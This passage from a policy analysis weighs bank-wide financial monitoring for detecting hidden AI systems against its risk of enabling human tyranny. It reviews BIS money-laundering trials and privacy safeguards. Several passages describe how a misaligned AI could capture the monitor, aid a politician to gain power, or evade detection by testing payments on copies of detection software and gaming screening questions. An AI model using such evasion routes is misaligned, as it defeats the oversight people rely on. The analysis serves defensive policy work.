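The rule leaves out this kind of temporary autocracy, which is probably much more likely than permanent autocracy. If ten years of autocracy were a hundredth as bad as lasting tyranny, and a monitor raised the probability of such a decade by 10 percentage points, the harm would equal that of a 0.1-point increase in the probability of lasting tyranny. That would cancel the entire benefit of the weaker monitor. Governments have already used financial powers against critics, so this harm is less speculative than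 either catastrophe.

### Capture of the monitor

The rule treats *a* and *b* as separate quantities, but the same monitor can raise or lower both risks. Suppose it catches enough hidden AI systems to cut the risk of an AI takeover by 0.5 points, but the chance that a misaligned AI analyst takes control of the monitor adds 0.2 points. Then *a* is 0.3. If the monitor catches only enough to cut the risk by 0.1 points, *a* is −0.1, and the monitor makes an AI takeover more likely.

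Human and AI takeovers can also lead to each other. People who stage a coup with AI must trust it with work that soldiers and officials would otherwise do, so a misaligned system could betray them and keep the power. A power-seeking AI system might also offer to help an ambitious politician and gain influence as the politician did. Courts and legislatures that can stop the politician therefore block one of the system's routes to power. A monitor that weakened these institutions would raise *b*, and some of the extra risk of a coup would become extra risk of AI takeover.

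On the other hand, financial monitoring could expose human plotters. An executive planning a coup might buy drones through shell companies or pay officials in secret, and investigators looking for a hidden AI system could find those payments by accident. That would lower *b*, perhaps enough to make it negative.

Financial surveillance works best against people outside the government. A president who plans to stay in power illegally can pay for it from the public budget, which leaves banks nothing unusual to flag, and may also control whoever does the monitoring. Secret loyalties are also hard to find through financial records, because an engineer can add one to an AI system without paying anybody.

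Whether the monitor does more good than harm can then depend on the strength of a country's institutions. Suppose the 4% risk of lasting tyranny consists of 3 points from people already in government and 1 point from outsiders. A monitor that stops 30% of the outsiders removes 0.3 points. In a country with independent courts and inspectors, it might make people in government only a tenth more likely to seize power, which adds 0.3 points, so *b* is zero. In a country with weak courts, it might make them a third more likely to do so, which adds a full point and raises *b* to 0.7 points, more than even the good monitor's benefit of 0.5.

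So the same software could be worth having in one country and dangerous in another. It could also become dangerous in the first country after a change of government, so officials would have to estimate that risk before building it.

### Evasion

A hidden AI system can learn how monitoring works and change its behaviour, but most ordinary people will go on using their accounts as before. Evasion therefore reduces *a* and leaves *b* about where it was. Suppose the 2% takeover risk is spread evenly over twenty years, at 0.1 points a year. The monitor removes a quarter of the risk for the first four years. AI systems then adapt, and it removes only a twentieth for the other sixteen:

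4 × 0.1 × 0.25 + 16 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.18 points.

Based on the system's early performance, its designers might have promised a benefit of 0.5 points, nearly three times what it would deliver, while the government would have twenty years of payment records.

The systems most likely to evade the monitor are also the most dangerous. An AI capable of taking over a country could probably work out how to make forty companies look unrelated. A less capable one might make a detectable mistake, such as paying all its nominees on the same morning. If a monitor catches 90% of hidden systems but the other 10% account for nearly all the danger, *a* is still small.

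Catching clumsy systems could also lead to stricter testing of stronger ones, which would reduce risks that the monitor could never detect directly. Bostrom expects governments to act much more decisively after spectacular warnings, and the public might demand it if investigators proved that even a weak AI system had secretly bought companies. This is a good reason to look for small cases, but it doesn't require complete coverage, because a search of a few sectors or a sample of companies might find one.

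### Comparing one programme with another

The rule as stated compares monitoring with doing nothing, but governments have other options, and a bank monitor helps only by finding systems that those options would miss. If audits of AI developers' logs would already catch four fifths of the systems the monitor could find, its *a* falls from 0.5 points to 0.1.

The same reasoning applies to narrower kinds of financial monitoring. The next set of invented numbers assumes equal losses and gives everything in percentage points:

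| Choice | *a* | *b* | *C* | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor large purchases of computing power | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | +0.24 |
| Monitor everyone's accounts | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Move from the narrow programme to the broad one | +0.20 | +0.35 | +0.04 | −0.19 |

Monitoring everyone would be better than doing nothing, and it would catch more hidden AI systems than the narrow programme. But expanding an existing narrow programme to cover everyone would make a country less safe. A minister who presented only the middle row could truthfully say that universal monitoring passed the test.

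The result could change if the most dangerous AI systems ran on computers that somebody else paid for, as in the invented case. Monitoring purchases might then remove only 0.05 points of risk. With the same *b* and *C*, its net benefit would be −0.01, and monitoring everyone would be the better choice. Before choosing, a government should therefore find out how hidden systems would probably obtain their computing power, which researchers can study without collecting anyone's bank records.

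### The case for a broad search

Supporters of a broad search can first argue that its harms are easier to reverse than an AI takeover. A country can compensate people for wrongly frozen accounts, repeal a surveillance law or vote out the party that passed it, but after a successful AI takeover, people might be unable to correct anything. Even a fairly small *a* could then outweigh a large everyday harm.

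They can add that *b* measures only the increase in risk. Banks already keep detailed records, and many governments can already obtain them easily. A new monitor might therefore help a would-be dictator much less than its critics fear, particularly if the law that created it also imposed safeguards that existing systems lack.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument can also support acting early. If governments will depend less on their citizens in future, now may be the best time to write strict rules and empower independent bodies to enforce them. A monitoring system built after a frightening incident would probably have fewer safeguards, and voters would have less leverage to demand them.

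This case is persuasive as a reason to prepare the system. Governments could fund research, write the rules and test detection software on fictitious networks before they collected any new data about the public. The case is less persuasive as a reason to switch the system on, because if 80,000 Hours is right about how AI could entrench a ruler, voters might not be able to undo a tyranny either.

### The case against it

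Opponents can argue that a broad monitor would probably fail when it mattered most. A very capable AI system could evade it, and a government planning to abuse power would control it. It would work best against weaker AI systems and less powerful people, which other institutions have a better chance of handling.

The programme's harms would also be more certain than its benefits. It would wrongly flag innocent people from the first day, while the reduction in takeover risk would remain a guess. Officials would find it very hard to learn that the programme had failed. If it found nothing, they could say that it had deterred hidden AI systems, or that the systems were hiding well and the search needed more data. A legislature that promised to end the programme if it proved useless might never have the evidence it needed.

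Opponents still need a way to deal with an AI system that has plenty of money and is outside any developer's control. Audits of developers' logs would not find it, and better air filters and secure computers would not reveal who owned forty companies. Some investigators would need to be able to trace money across several banks and have the legal authority to act quickly.

Investigators could wait to search financial records until a developer reported a missing model or a nominee became suspicious and talked. Starting from a lead, they would examine far fewer people, and a judge could check their reasons. They would miss an AI system that left no lead, which is a serious gap if such systems are likely. There is currently little evidence on how likely they are, whereas the political abuse of financial powers is well documented.

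The case against a permanent search of everyone's accounts by a single agency is stronger than the case for it, especially in a country where courts cannot restrain the government. That could change if investigators confirmed that an AI system had controlled companies through nominees for months. Estimates of *a* should then rise considerably, and engineers would have their first real example on which to test detection software.

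## Detecting networks without a central file of names

A search for hidden networks has to compare records from many banks, but those records might not have to include names or be kept in one government file. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has tested this idea twice, both times by looking for money launderers in invented payment data.

### Project Aurora

The researchers in the first trial needed data in which they already knew who the criminals were, so they simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries (BIS Innovation Hub, *Project Aurora*, 2023). They mapped who would normally pay whom, generated payments from the map and checked the totals against real statistics. Then they added two kinds of laundering. In layering, money leaves one account, spreads through several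 layers of other accounts and comes together again at the end. In smurfing, launderers split cash into deposits too small to trigger a report.

The researchers ran several detection methods on records from one bank, from one country and from all six countries combined. The usual fixed rules, applied at a single bank, found at most 25% of the launderers. The best model, a graph neural network, learns from the connections between accounts as well as from the payments. It found about 80% of the launderers when it used the records from all six countries.

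Pooling the records produced only part of this improvement. Compared with fixed rules, better models cut false alarms by about 40% using a single bank's records and by about 75% using records pooled nationally. More than half of the national gain therefore came from better software, which a bank can install without sharing its records.

The team then tested three privacy-enhancing techniques:

- **Homomorphic encryption** lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it.
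- **Local differential privacy** adds random noise to each record before it leaves the bank.
- **Federated learning** lets banks train a shared model on their own data and send out only the changes to the model.

Encrypting everything proved impossible, because the encrypted data were too large to handle even for this small simulated economy. The researchers instead encrypted the details that identify people and added noise to the payment data. They compared four ways of working together:

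| Arrangement | Launderers found | Cut in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data pooled in each country | about 60% | close to 80% |
| Protected data pooled across borders | about 75% | 80% |
| National pools that train a shared model | 70% | over 75% |
| Data left at each bank, with a shared model | slightly under 70% | 40% |

Leaving the data at each bank looks best for privacy, and this decentralised arrangement found nearly as many launderers as the cross-border pool. But it often missed the links between them, and only those links would reveal the forty companies. It also wrongly flagged more people. For every 1,000 false alarms from fixed rules, the cross-border pool would produce 200 and the decentralised arrangement 600, so the design that better protects everyone's records can put three times as many innocent people under suspicion.

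The BIS Innovation Hub warns that encrypted records are not anonymous, since anyone with the key can trace them back to a person. It also left open who would receive the alerts, which matters a great deal for the concentration of power. Keeping them on a central server would give its operator a national list of suspects, a risk that could be avoided by sending them back to each bank.

### Project Hertha

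In the second trial, the BIS and the Bank of England tested how much a payment system's operator could help banks detect money laundering while seeing very little data. *Project Hertha* (BIS Innovation Hub, 2025) used a simulated year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. Each of eight simulated banks had full data on its own customers. The operator could see payments across all eight banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and codes for the sender and recipient. It gave accounts risk scores, which the banks used in their own models.

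| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using its scores | Reported gain over banks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patterns | 44% | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Unfamiliar patterns | 33% | 31% | 41% | 26% |

About 1% of accounts were illicit, and each method flagged the 1% it rated riskiest. Among 100,000 accounts, the banks alone would flag 440 of the 1,000 illicit ones and 560 innocent ones. With the payment system's scores, they would flag 490 illicit accounts and 510 innocent ones. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the overall gain "material, but small". The scores helped most with schemes spread over many accounts at many banks, and in some of these they doubled accuracy.

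A system without names did nearly as well as banks that knew their customers, which is encouraging. But the simulation had no company accounts, so it could not have contained anything like the forty companies. The AI-run accounts in the earlier example, 1,000 among 300 million, are also 3,000 times rarer than Hertha's launderers.

A search for hidden AI systems would also lack confirmed cases to train models on. Hertha's best models were trained on labelled examples of laundering. Models trained without labels, which looked for anything unusual, found 6% of the illicit accounts, and 92–95% of their flags were wrong.

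### What simulated criminals cannot show

The designers of a simulation decide how its criminals behave. In Aurora, no laundering scheme lasted more than 14 days, whereas the forty companies bought their shares over three years. The researchers also assumed that criminals' habits stayed the same. Hertha's "unfamiliar" patterns were three kinds of laundering left out of the training data. This tests whether a model can recognise a new scheme, but none of the simulated criminals changed tactics after the model caught someone.

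Real launderers adapt to detection. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models launderers who study past account freezes to estimate the detection threshold, then split payments or switch accounts to stay below it. A capable AI system could also test its planned payments on its own copy of similar detection software. The trials therefore give an upper estimate of what the same methods would find against such a system.

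Later trials have not filled this gap. *Swift AI innovation creates blueprint for banks to stop fraud faster* (Swift, 2025) reported that Swift and 13 banks had trained a shared model without moving customer data. The model found twice as many known frauds as one trained on a single bank's data, but the ten million transactions were artificial. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* page also announced real-world trials in July 2025, but no results are available so far.

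Researchers have tested sharing methods on real cryptocurrency records, with mixed results. *FedGraph-VASP* (2026) scores models on both the share of criminals they find and the share of their flags that are correct, with 1 being perfect. Its method scored 0.508 on Bitcoin data, against 0.453 for a rival. On Ethereum data it scored 0.635, below the 0.785 of models trained without sharing.

Five Dutch banks with 9.8 billion payments a year set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to monitor real payments jointly and find patterns that no single bank could spot, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. O'Donoghue (2024), in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, reported that the banks were closing it because they considered its model incompatible with a new EU regulation. One conflict, according to Mondaq's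 *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*, was that the scheme covered low-risk customers as well as high-risk ones. A search for nominees would have the same legal problem, because people with genuine passports and tidy accounts look low-risk.

### Seven safeguards and their weak points

**Replacing names with codes** that require a court order to unmask mainly protects individuals from thieves and nosy employees. As in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), though, a pattern can still identify someone, for example when a coded account receives a minister's salary. Encryption may not hide the pattern either. *Privacy-Preserving GNN Inference on Financial Transaction Graphs via Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) proposes a system in which banks encrypt the details of transactions but leave the connections between accounts visible to the central server.

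Leaving data with the banks and sending questions to them means there is no complete file to steal or browse. It can also limit what the banks exchange. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) notes that both banks in a payment already know its amount, time and direction, so designers can ask whether any further detail improves detection enough to justify sharing it. The summaries that banks share can still leak information, however. *FedGraph-VASP* reports partly reconstructing the original data from its summaries. Leaving data with the banks also does little against a government that can give them orders. In 2022, Canada's banks held their own records and still froze about 257 accounts within days.

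Zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal one fact and nothing else, reduce what people have to disclose. A customer could prove that a bank has checked her identity without showing her passport. But each of the forty directors could truthfully prove the same thing. Metadata, meaning information about a payment other than its contents, may also leak. *Privacy in wholesale cross-border payments* lists this among the main weaknesses in the design of Project Agorá, a prototype by seven central banks and more than forty financial firms that shows payment details only to those who need them.

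**Logs open to an outside auditor** deter officials who fear discovery. But the auditor sees a search only after it has happened, and may not recognise it as political if its stated purpose sounds ordinary. ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* reported that the Dutch scheme would have regular independent audits to keep it from straying beyond its purpose. The SEC proposed yearly outside examinations of how exchanges protect CAT data, along with secure workspaces for using it, but withdrew the plan in June 2025. In its June 2026 letter to the SEC, the brokers' group SIFMA complained that outsiders cannot judge the CAT's security because nobody has disclosed its practices.

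**Expiry dates** reduce both risks, since neither a thief nor a later government can search deleted records. They fail when someone has kept a copy. The exchanges may now delete CAT data after three years, but the SEC wrote that regulators who need older data would have to download and keep it or ask firms for it. SIFMA objects that these downloads could put bulk copies in less secure places. It also has a financial reason to object, because its members would have to answer the extra requests.

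**Separate bodies for detecting networks and freezing accounts** mainly limit power, because no single agency can both find an opposition party's donors and block their money. The separation offers little protection if one minister appoints the heads of both bodies, or if the second body freezes whatever the first one flags.

**A ban on other uses** addresses repurposing directly, and Canada's Federal Court of Appeal listed such a ban among the safeguards missing from the 2022 order. Like the EU's legitimate-interest rule for ownership registers, its effect depends on who interprets it. Exchanges may use CAT data only for regulation. SIFMA says it knows of no such limit on the SEC using the data to write rules, and that the SEC relied heavily on the data for four proposals in 2022 and 2023. Writing better rules is a harmless use, but it shows how readily an agency puts data it already has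 to new uses.

### From a coded cluster to names

These safeguards work better together. Suppose a law permits one search, for groups of at least twenty accounts that received money from the same source and bought shares in the same company. Banks and brokers give every account a new code for each search, so that nobody can connect the results with earlier ones. With invented numbers, the search might go like this:

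| Stage | What happens | Groups left | Names revealed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software compares coded records and reports only the number and size of matching groups | 600 | 0 |
| 2 | Banks answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the source is an employer with a registered staff savings plan | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | An analyst reads the dates and amounts of payments for about 1,200 coded accounts | 3 | 0 |
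| 4 | A judge lets investigators learn who is behind the source and two members of each group | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | A second order unmasks the other 38 members of the remaining group | 1 | 47 |
| 6 | A different court freezes the shares and quickly hears the owners | 1 | 47 |

At stage 4, two of the groups are found to be an investment club and a large family. In the third group, both directors describe an investor they have never met, which justifies the second order. Investigators have learned the names of six innocent account holders and must notify them. The banks delete the links among the other cleared accounts. An independent lawyer argues against each request before the judge, because the account holders cannot do so themselves.

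The judge would also need a legal reason to unmask anyone, since owning 0.8% of a company is lawful. US law provides one, because people who act together to hold more than 5% of a listed company's shares must disclose their combined stake.

A human analyst would see only 1,200 accounts, compared with the 300,000 wrongly flagged accounts in the earlier example. But software would still have to process everybody's payments at stage 1, as in any search for unknown links. Nobody knows how many innocent groups a real search would match. If stage 1 produced 600,000 groups, the later stages would either overwhelm the staff or become a formality.

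A hidden AI system could also study the path. If it knew the questions at stage 2, it could set up an employer and a staff savings plan for its nominees. Keeping the questions secret would make that harder but would also stop the public from checking whether they are fair.

### When the government changes the rules

Under this system, a dishonest analyst who wanted to find an opposition party's donors would need an approved search, a judge's order and an auditor who noticed nothing. But a government with a majority in the legislature could remove these obstacles by law. It could approve the search, let a minister sign the orders and appoint a friendlier auditor. In an emergency it might not need a vote first, as Canada's cabinet showed.

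Technical limits can be just as easy to change. Kiffmeister (2026), in *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261013)*, summarises Project Aurum, a BIS prototype that builds privacy into digital cash and lets central banks adjust its settings to suit their policies. A country could begin with strong privacy, and a later government could reduce it without building anything new.

Splitting the key among several institutions is harder to undo quietly. Suppose matching a code to a name requires four of five key holders: a court, the data-protection authority, the central bank, an auditor and the largest opposition party. A government that controls three of them cannot identify anyone through the system. But banks must know their customers' names, so the government could still order every bank to list the people who pay the opposition's printer.

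No search design can remove that power, but a poor one can add to it. A permanent pool of payment records, even with codes in place of names, would show a hostile government who is connected to whom. If the banks instead deleted the links after each search, that government would inherit only rules and software. It would have to order a new search from many banks, whose employees might refuse or reveal the order. Deleting the links need not weaken detection much, because US banks must keep records of larger transfers for five years. A new search could therefore still cover all three years in which the forty companies bought their shares.
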